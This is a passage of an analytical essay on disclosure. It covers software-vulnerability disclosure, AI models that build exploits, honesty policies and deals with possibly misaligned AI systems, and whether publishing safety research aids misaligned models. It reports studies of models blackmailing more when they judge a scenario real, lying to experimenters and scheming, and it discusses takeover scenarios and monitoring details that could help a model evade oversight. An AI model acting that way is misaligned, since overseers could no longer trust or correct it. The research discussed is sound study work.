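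AI could further shorten the time attackers need. Turning a flaw into an **exploit**, a working method of attack, used to take rare skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do this and also combine several flaws into a complete attack. They worried about this more than about the model's ability to find flaws.

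Project Zero's case for publishing unpatched flaws depends partly on few people having the skill to turn a report into a working attack. The team argues that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another flaw instead. If a model can easily build the rest, a report may enable attacks by people who couldn't have carried them out otherwise. But AI also makes attackers more likely to find a flaw on their own, which weakens the case for keeping it secret. Together, these changes favour telling the vendor sooner and releasing and installing patches faster.

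### An alert without the details

On July 29, 2025, Project Zero began a trial policy called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of privately reporting a flaw, the team now announces the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It still withholds the technical details until the usual date (Willis, 2025).

The alert is for companies that build other people's software into their own products. A phone maker may use a graphics chip whose manufacturer has already written a patch, but the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone maker includes the patch in an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". With an early alert, the phone maker knows to start asking the chip maker about a patch.

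Project Zero wants its alerts to have the belief effect on phone makers without the capability effect on attackers. Willis writes that the alerts leave out anything the team believes would materially help someone find the flaw. People already expect a complex product to contain flaws, so an alert does much less to start a search than the rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations did. Alerts could still help attackers decide where to look, especially if many in a short time concern the same part of one product.

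Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that alerts without a severity rating could cause needless panic. A rating would reassure people about minor flaws, but it would also help attackers choose which flaws to pursue. Because Project Zero announces every flaw the same way, readers can't pick out the serious ones. Willis expects unfixed flaws to get some extra attention at first, but thinks most people now accept that all complicated software has them.

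Schneier also objected that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. One of his readers replied that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. The 2026 list gives both some support. On November 3, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadline were in Apple's products and three were in Google's. Five of the six that had passed their deadline without a patch were in Google's. The team evidently doesn't hide its own company's failures, but a rule applied equally can still hurt one competitor more than another.

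Apple sends updates directly to its users, so there is usually no phone maker in between to alert. Willis acknowledged that the policy might bring such vendors only unwelcome attention, but said they accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

Vendors had fixed another 57 of the flaws reported in 2026, half of them within 42 days. The trial was meant to shorten the time before a patch protects users' devices. The list has a column for the date a patch first protected a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57, so the list can't yet show whether early alerts get patches to users faster.

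Another of Schneier's readers questioned the 90-day period itself. He argued that language models are well suited to working out a flaw from its patch and then finding similar flaws elsewhere. A vendor that patches one product first may therefore give attackers a way into its other products, even if nobody publishes details.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of companies and security researchers instead of releasing the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the access programme as an effort to secure critical software.

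| What Anthropic disclosed | Who received it |
|---|---|
| The model's existence, its test results and a general account of what it had found | Everyone |
| Use of the model, for defensive work only | About 50 partners at first |
| Details of an unpatched flaw | Whoever was responsible for fixing it |

More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing*. Anthropic planned to publish details of the withheld flaws within 135 days of reporting them, in line with the usual convention of 90 days for a patch and about 45 more for users to install it.

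Giving Glasswing partners the model had an advantage over giving them a list of flaws, because they could search their own code and fix what they found without telling anyone else. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. But the model could also help an attacker, so Anthropic had to trust every partner's intentions and security. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the terms limited partners to "defensive security work".

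Anthropic's approach made its claims harder to check. In an update on the project, Anthropic calls published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what AI models can do, because the best evidence has to stay secret until users are safe. A hash commitment wouldn't have solved this, because it can't show how serious a flaw is. Readers had to rely on a few examples and Anthropic's word, which is partly why a competitor could dismiss the announcement as marketing.

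In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but wasn't sure how much Mythos improved the search for flaws in practice. The jump supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since the company's researchers had worried most about exploitation.

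By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under its deadline in 11 years. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the partners were mostly searching their own code and Project Zero chooses difficult targets. Even so, policies designed for a small number of reports may not work when there are many more.

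Suppose a volunteer project can fix ten flaws a month and receives 100 reports on the same day. A strict 90-day deadline would expose the 70 flaws it hadn't yet fixed. If the finder waits for all the patches, the last flaw stays secret for ten months, and others may find it with their own models before then. Mitra and Ransbotham's result about busy periods suggests that publishing everything at once would be especially risky. The finder could help by sending the worst flaws first, with a suggested patch for each, and by paying for more people to review the patches.

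The restriction could only give defenders a temporary head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought it necessary but expected similar abilities to spread before long. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A flaw reported on the day of the announcement would still have been within the usual 90-day disclosure window. Defenders' remaining head start therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked and on how soon another developer released a comparable model without them.

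In October, Anthropic replaced the original partnership with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This opens the models to many defenders who weren't among the first partners, but Anthropic also has to judge many more applicants, any of whom could be an attacker posing as a defender.

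## What to tell an AI system whose goals are uncertain

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had to judge the people who would use its models. A developer also has to judge the model itself, because the developer gives the model information through training data, instructions and tests without being sure what aims it has acquired. Researchers call an AI system **aligned** if it shares its developers' aims and **misaligned** if it doesn't.

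### How much to let it see

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who wants an AI's help in choosing patients for a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. Suppose the designer knows that 40 of 100 patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The designer can let the AI use an attribute that splits the patients into two groups. The AI then reports how many in each group need treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its figures must add up to 40 because the designer can check the total.

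If the attribute identifies exactly the 40 patients who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this and the designer gains 40. A misaligned AI can report that none of those 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. This still adds up to 40 patients needing treatment, so the designer treats those 60, none of whom need it.

A smaller group limits the damage. If the attribute separates just under 20 patients from the rest, the AI can get those patients treated wrongly, but it can't get the rest treated. Even if the rest included all 40 patients in need, those 40 would make up less than half of them.

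| What the AI can use | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute separating just under 20 patients | +20 | −20 |
| An attribute separating 40 patients | +40 | −60 |

A designer who weights the best case by the chance that the AI is aligned should reveal nothing if that chance is below 50%, choose the smaller group if it is between 50% and 67%, and choose the larger group if it is above 67%. The best case also assumes that the attribute turns out to be a perfect guide, which real attributes rarely are.

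### Why a true offer may fail

A developer may also need the AI to believe a true statement. Suppose a company offers a misaligned system a payment in return for evidence of its misalignment. The payment is worth 10 to the system. It loses 4 by confessing, because the company will probably retrain or retire it. The system expects to gain by accepting only if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 40%.

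Developers routinely test models in invented situations. If nine out of ten offers to pay a system for evidence have been tests with no payment behind them, a system that knows this should refuse the tenth, even though it is real. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares this to the boy who cried wolf. Both sides lose, because they would otherwise have traded the evidence for payment.

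There is little evidence about how models respond to real offers. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The result suggests that offers can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't show that payment helps.

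### Marking the truth

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies decide in advance when they will be honest with their models. He makes three suggestions, which a company could adopt separately or together.

One policy is for a company never to deceive an AI system about the kinds of deal the company might one day want to make sincerely, such as paying the system for information about its aims or for help with safety research. Another is to use an **honesty string**, a fixed sequence of characters that the company includes only when everything it is telling the model is true. A third is to compensate a system that helps people at its own expense, especially if they had deceived it. A system that trusted this promise could act as if an offer were genuine, because the company would cover the system's losses if the offer turned out to be false.

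Finnveden accepts some deception, because developers may have good reason to train a model on false information about weapons, so that criminals can't learn much from it, or to keep it unsure about the safety measures around it. He points out that they could get most of the benefit without lying, by telling the model that some of what it has seen on a subject is false, but not which parts. If a model learns that three of the ten claims it has read are false, there are 120 possible sets of three. The defenders who told intruders that a network contained decoys, without identifying them, relied on the same kind of uncertainty. Finnveden adds that the most capable misaligned systems would probably guess anyway that developers do this, so admitting it gives away little.

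Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to intentionally deceive a model in any statement between two special tags, with two exceptions. Pretraining data may contain the tags next to false statements, since people will discuss the policy online. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained those models not to trust the tags.

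Only a few designated employees could use the tags. The company would filter the tags and anything similar out of customers' messages. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The draft also protects employees who report violations.

The company would use the tags rarely, and Forethought says that their absence shouldn't normally count as evidence of deception. That is reasonable for everyday messages, nearly all of which would be untagged. An untagged offer of a large payment is different, because a company that meant it could have used the tags. The draft therefore also bars the company from making false offers of cooperation, even untagged ones, to a model that doesn't understand the honesty policy.

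These rules make some research harder. It is hard to run experiments in which a model believes it works for a reckless company, or doesn't know it is an AI, if the model keeps the real policy in mind. Developers also sometimes need to test a model against every message an attacker might send, including false offers with forged tags. Finnveden accepts that a company may have to choose, for each model, between testing it in this way and being able to make promises the model can believe.

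### Forged marks and implanted beliefs

One reader of *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single defector could make the honesty string useless, and that millions of people would be tempted to misuse it. Finnveden replied that the company can filter the string out of what customers send. In the payment example, the string doesn't need to be perfect. If one marked offer in four is a forgery, the system's chance of being paid is still 75%, above the 40% it needs to accept. If forgeries outnumber real offers by two to one, the chance falls to 33% and the system should refuse.

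Filtering works only while the company controls access to the model. Anyone who can download or retrain it can present the string alongside a lie. The company could keep the string secret and publish its hash, but Forethought notes that a model can't easily check a hash without outside software, and the company could fake that software's output.

A more basic doubt arises because the developer controls training and could train a model to believe in an honesty policy that doesn't exist. The programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model could inspect each other, but here only the developer can inspect the other party. Another reader of *Being honest with AIs* concluded that an AI can't really consent to cooperate with its creator, and suggested arbitration by neutral groups that have technical skill but no models of their own.

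Finnveden suggests making commitments publicly and early. People will then discuss them all over the internet, and a capable model may recognise that this record would be hard to fake. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that a system doing AI research inside a company would be well placed to judge how hard, because to be useful it would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how well developers can implant false beliefs. But the argument works only if some evidence remains too hard to fake, so the post suggests that developers consider halting some research on implanting beliefs. That would be a real sacrifice, because the same techniques make safety tests more realistic.

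### Who can bind the company

An AI system deciding whether to accept an offer has to consider both whether the offer is genuine and whether the company will pay. Suppose a quarter of marked offers are forged and the company keeps only half of its real promises. The chance of payment is then 37.5%, and the system should refuse. The company could offer more, but it would then be more tempted to break its promise.

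Companies sometimes change their pledges. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments on pausing and to restore the credibility of its commitments. An honesty policy would have the same weakness unless it stated which parts the company could change and how. Forethought says in its draft that any real policy should do this, but it hasn't worked out the process.

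Companies lack the authority or resources to keep some promises to an AI system. A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argued that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for their government or for humanity. The post's author agreed, and would be happy for governments to take over the negotiations if they took the risk seriously. In Finnveden's extreme example, a system gives up an 80% chance of taking over the world, and no company could give it anything close to 80% of the world's future resources in return. He thinks a company should be open about such limits, and doubts that any deal would do much to restrain a system that was likely to succeed in taking over.

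An AI also has no legal standing to sue or to own property, so people could take back whatever they had given it. In the main example in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the company would donate to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that the company sign contracts with people the AI trusts, because courts already enforce contracts between humans. Forethought mentions that a company could also sign a contract to pay a penalty whenever it violated its honesty policy.

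The simplest solution is to avoid long-term promises. The taxonomy favours quick, irreversible payments by the company in exchange for something it can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment. A system's promise to behave well for years is much harder to buy, since the company can't verify it and the system's aims may change. Transformer points out that even paying for evidence is risky, because a model might interpret a reward for evidence of past scheming as a reason to scheme and keep a record of it.

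### Publishing safety research that is incomplete

Safety researchers write their papers mainly for one another, but later AI systems learn from those papers too, because developers train models on much of the public internet. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that a misaligned system can learn from them what its developers look for, much as a leaked exam helps a student who hasn't learned the subject. The essay cites a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was being tested and 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real. This is evidence that the model's behaviour varied with its beliefs about its situation, but not that it got those beliefs from published research.

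Some researchers reply that a system capable of defeating its developers could work all this out unaided. If so, publishing it would save the system very little time. This argument is weaker for intermediate systems, which might be able to use an idea they couldn't have thought of. What the first dangerous system could discover also matters more than what the strongest future system could.

Partial results might also mislead human readers. Suppose a researcher finds a way to specify the right goal for a system, but no way to tell whether the system has adopted that goal or is only pretending. A laboratory racing its rivals might treat the method as a complete solution and go ahead. The researcher can state the method's limits when publishing it, but this won't help if the laboratory doesn't believe that pretending is a serious problem.

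However, researchers who keep partial results to themselves have to finish the work alone and find all their own mistakes. Swire similarly argued for publishing encryption methods because they improve when outside experts attack them. A flaw in a safety method may be just as hard for its inventor to see, and finding it after a powerful system is in use could be too late. Researchers can get some criticism without publishing by showing their work to five or twenty colleagues, though a small group is more likely to share blind spots.

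Unlike other disclosers, AI developers choose their models' training data, so they could leave certain papers out while keeping them available to human researchers. Whether this would help depends partly on how much training on such papers affects a model.

### The "Alignment Pretraining" experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI in a model's training text changes how the model behaves. They compared four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

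One model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI chose the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned one in the fourth's.

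The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used for the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
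|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Developers normally follow this first stage with **post-training**, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples.

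The aligned documents seem to have changed the model's beliefs with almost no effect on its capabilities. Its average score on general tests fell by four percentage points, but its expectations of how an AI assistant would act changed, and it then acted accordingly. The filtered model's lower score suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so a model can apparently read about such actions without becoming more dangerous.

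The misaligned examples had a much weaker effect. They made no difference on the held-back questions, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. The filter removed fiction and news along with research, so the experiment can't show what safety papers contribute. The models were far too weak to use a paper against their developers, the danger that worries critics of publication. Answering a two-choice question is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once.

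### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 of them after the first stage of training, then trained the model to reason, with no separate safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, documents about aligned AI still improved the results and documents about misaligned AI still worsened them, but the effects were smaller. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI.

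Two months later, researchers at Anthropic reported a more lasting effect with different documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They combined stories about well-behaved AIs with documents about the constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The combination cut the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived later training by trial and error. The models had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the test, so they couldn't have read about it during that stage.

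The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the companies used different models, documents and tests. The results may differ because Anthropic's documents gave reasons. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

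None of this gives an individual author much reason to stay silent for fear of setting a bad example. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" and argues that later training usually outweighs such effects. The amount of text used in training supports the first point. Tice and colleagues added more than five billion tokens to their training data, while a 10,000-word paper would be about one part in 40 million of all the text their models were trained on.

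A technical detail may not need that much repetition, because a model can use a single clear description if it finds one. Tice and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might add examples of good behaviour and filter out some especially harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how they monitor models. Researchers could still publish for human readers, but every developer would have to filter web searches as well as training data.

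## Weighing a disclosure

Someone who publishes a safety method or a software flaw has to compare the benefit to honest readers with the harm hostile ones might do. Simple arithmetic helps if the publisher is willing to estimate both roughly.

### A threshold for trust

Suppose a laboratory is considering showing a finding to an outside group. If the group is honest, sharing is worth 10. If it is hostile, the finding saves it two years of work, and each year that it has the finding early does 15 in damage. If *h* is the chance that the group is hostile, sharing pays when

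$$10(1-h) > 2 \times 15 \times h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad h < 25\%$$

More generally, if *B* is the benefit, *T* the time saved in years and *D* the damage per year, the laboratory should share when

$$h < \frac{B}{B + TD}$$

The time saved depends on what the hostile group would have learned anyway.

| Without the disclosure, a hostile group would | Average time saved | Share if the chance of hostility is below |
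|---|---|---|
| Work it out alone in two years | 2 years | 25% |
| Have an even chance of learning it in six months, and otherwise need two years | 1.25 years | 35% |
| Learn it in six months | 0.5 years | 57% |
| Know it already | None | 100% |

The threshold becomes very low when the damage is catastrophic. If the damage were 1,500 for each year instead of 15, the laboratory could share only when the chance of hostility was below about 0.3%, and few background checks can justify that much confidence.

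The calculation so far counts only the capability effect on a hostile group. If the news also deters the group from something, and that is worth 5 to the laboratory, the threshold rises from 25% to 29%. If the news instead provokes the group into doing another 5 in damage, the threshold falls to 22%.

Publication needs a different calculation, because honest readers benefit whether or not a hostile one is also reading. If publishing is worth 10 in all and a hostile reader would do 30 in damage, the laboratory should publish only if the chance of a hostile reader is below a third. If 50 groups could use the finding and each has an independent 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 39%, which is above that threshold.

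### When waiting is worth the delay

A laboratory that withholds a secret can still share it later, but disclosure is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this kind of asymmetry is a reason to delay an irreversible choice when more information is expected.

Suppose the chance of hostility is 20%. Sharing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so it passes the test. But if a six-month check would reveal for certain whether the group is hostile, and the delay cuts the benefit from 10 to 8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. With such a check, the laboratory should share at once only if the chance of hostility is below about 6%. Even a check that detects only half of hostile groups makes waiting worth 3.4.

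Waiting has this value only if the laboratory might learn something that would change its decision. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and describes how Anthropic shared its lattice findings privately in November before publishing them at the end of the month. Such a delay is useful if the people consulted might find a reason to change the announcement.

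Keeping a secret can also do permanent harm. Press reports say that the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it learned that somebody had stolen its tool. It then told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. An earlier warning would have given them more time to do so.

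### Several holders of the same secret

If several people hold a secret, any one of them can release it. Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that it comes out is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that this can happen even if every holder cares only about the common good, and they called the problem the **unilateralist's curse**. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

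Bostrom and colleagues propose a **principle of conformity**, which discourages holders from acting alone. Holders can follow it by discussing the decision, voting, or deferring to the others' judgement. The table compares ways of deciding, assuming that each of the five holders has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether publishing is a good idea.

| How the holders decide | Chance of publishing when they shouldn't | Chance of publishing when they should |
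|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Each that favours publishing tosses a coin first | 23% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The coin toss is for holders who can't talk to one another. A holder's decision to publish matters only if the other four hold back, and four refusals are strong evidence that publishing is a mistake. If good and bad disclosures are equally common and equally important, a coin toss is very close to the best rule that all five could follow separately. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect every agent, since rational ones can allow for it.

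A vote among the holders works much better, but they have to know who the others are. Asking another laboratory whether it has found the same weakness may reveal it. A trusted outsider can solve this if every holder reports to it privately, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with the US government.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the opposite, that acting without general consent usually does more good than harm. Five independent holders release more secrets that should stay hidden than a single holder does, but they also miss fewer chances to publish something useful. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the numbers above imply that five holders do better than one when more than about 76% of the secrets they hold should be released. That may well be true of ordinary scientific results, but it is less likely for working attacks.

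People may also conform enough already. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that an instinct to go along with the group, which looks excessive in someone deciding alone, might be about right when several people could each release something dangerous. If so, telling people to conform more would make them too cautious.

The curse is weaker if all five holders rely on the same mistaken evidence. They will then tend to make the same mistake, so the chance of a wrongful release stays closer to 10% than to 41%, and a vote would help much less. If every holder has a veto, the problem reverses, and five people who each wrongly object 10% of the time would block 41% of the disclosures that should go ahead.

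### Harms that are easy to overlook

A discloser can only quantify a harm it has thought of. Bostrom's 2011 paper on **information hazards**, the risks of spreading true information, is a useful checklist. These are some of his categories, with examples from earlier cases.

| Hazard | Source of the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The quantum circuits that Google withheld |
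| Idea | A general idea, even without details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention | Pointing out which ideas or facts matter | A list that suggests which algorithms are weak |
| Template | An example that others imitate | Stories in which AI systems misbehave |
| Signalling | What a message reveals about its sender | A safety warning that shows a laboratory is ahead |
| Knowing too much | Others learn who has the secret | A proof that tells criminals whom to rob |

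Removing the details from a paper deals only with the first of these.

Honest recipients can also cause harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a safety improvement makes an AI system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release earns the developer 10, and an accident would cost society 400, of which the developer would pay 50. The developer releases the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2.5%. A published method that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% therefore leads the developer to release the system, at an expected net loss to society of 30. *B* in the formula is then negative, so sharing the method is not worthwhile, however much the recipient's intentions can be trusted.

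### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. They called this the **offence-defence balance** of scientific knowledge. It depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether publication leads defenders to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how widely they can put it in place.

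Suppose attackers need six months to turn a published method into an attack, and damage continues until defenders have a solution. If nobody publishes, there is a chance *c* that attackers find the method themselves, and defenders start work only when the attacks begin. If the solution takes *F* years and attackers need *A* years after publication, the expected time under attack is *cF* without publication and *F* − *A* with it, or zero if the solution is ready first. Publication is better when

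$$c > \frac{F - A}{F}$$

A software patch that reaches everyone within three months arrives before the attacks, so publishing is better whenever there is any chance that attackers would find the flaw. But if the method produces convincing fake voices, and banks and families need four years to find other ways of checking who is calling, publishing is better only if the chance that attackers would find the method is above 87.5%.

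Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing their conclusions from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because programmers can usually fix it, but misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions, which change slowly. Even in software, disclosure now seems to favour defenders less. If attackers need five days to exploit a published flaw and a patch takes 90 days to write and install, immediate publication is better only if the chance of independent discovery is above 94%, so it makes more sense to tell the vendor first.

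Bostrom's 2017 article on openness in AI development also considers the effect on competition. He expected sharing research and code to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because it spreads useful technology. He worried that in the long term it would keep rivals so close together that the leader couldn't pause for safety work without being overtaken. He thought openness about safety methods and a project's goals was more clearly desirable, since outsiders could then improve the methods and monitor the goals.

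Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, so Bostrom's two kinds of openness can't always be separated. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some such findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. In the formula, this reduces *B* somewhat but makes *h* much lower.

### Reviews by governments and scientists

The US government uses the **Vulnerabilities Equities Process** to decide whether to report the software flaws its agencies discover or keep them for spying. A board from about ten departments and agencies considers each flaw under a charter the White House published in 2017. Its members ask how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence.

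These are roughly the inputs to the formula, with one addition: the government loses an intelligence source when it discloses a flaw, even if no hostile reader learns anything from the disclosure. The charter also allows choices between secrecy and disclosure, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, which makes sense because the government can still disclose the flaw later but can't take back a disclosure. According to an unclassified report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in earlier years. The report doesn't give the number of flaws kept secret.

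The NSA provides the board's secretariat and is also one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy. Soghoian argues that the process is biased toward secrecy. Outsiders can't check this claim without knowing how many flaws are kept secret.

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011 with less preparation. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

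This would have worked only if public health researchers could still get the details, and officials found no practical way to share them with those researchers alone. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The US board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. By then the members had heard that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had feared, and that the details might help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

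The delay was useful because it produced information that changed the board's decision. But the board started late, after the experiments were finished, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the papers, so withholding them could not have kept the work fully secret. Nobody is known to have misused the work since, but this is weak evidence that the board was right, because even if publication had created a small risk of a pandemic, it would probably not have caused one.

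### The December 2026 statement

The cryptography warnings at the start of this account also came from a choice among several levels of disclosure. Foreign intelligence services were certain to read whatever the NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI published, so *h* was effectively 100%. The decision therefore depended on the benefit, the time saved and the damage. Here is an example with invented numbers, again assuming 15 in damage for each year earlier that a hostile service gets a working attack.

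| What is published | Benefit to defenders | Time saved for a hostile service | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning without algorithms | 10 | 2 months | 7.5 |
| A warning that names the algorithms | 12 | 6 months | 4.5 |
| The full method | 13 | 2 years | −17 |

Defenders can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it, so publishing the method adds little for them and a great deal for attackers. Almost any plausible estimate of these benefits and harms supports the companies' decision to withhold it. Withholding the exact discovery dates was also sensible, because a rival could have used them to infer how long the search took and perhaps how strong a model it needed.

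Whether to name the algorithms is a closer call. On these numbers, the NSA was right not to name them on December 2, but the secret soon became harder to keep. Valsorda published his inference about 256-bit elliptic curves. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one of them, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. If a hostile service had already saved five of the six months by reading such posts, official confirmation would save it only one more, doing 1.25 in damage and bringing defenders an extra 2 in benefit.

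Vagueness also had drawbacks. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and knock out important systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared that week as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. Naming the algorithms might not have calmed them, because Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve and confirmation could have made its price fall further.

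The joint statement of December 5 was partly meant to repair this. It also gave rival laboratories a clue about what their own models might find. But the NSA had already attributed the discoveries to AI companies, so rivals probably learned only a little from the statement.

Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third team may soon find them too, which strengthens the case for a fast warning. But if both companies succeeded because they had similar models, a service without such models could still be years from finding the weaknesses.

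Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so *D* was close to zero, and publication could help people decide whether to adopt HAWK.

The damage from publishing the December findings should also fall with time. Martin reported that Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Once nearly everyone has migrated, the companies can publish their methods at much less risk. Traffic that spies recorded before then will remain exposed, so each month without a warning would have done harm that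 later disclosure couldn't undo.

### Whether to slow the research

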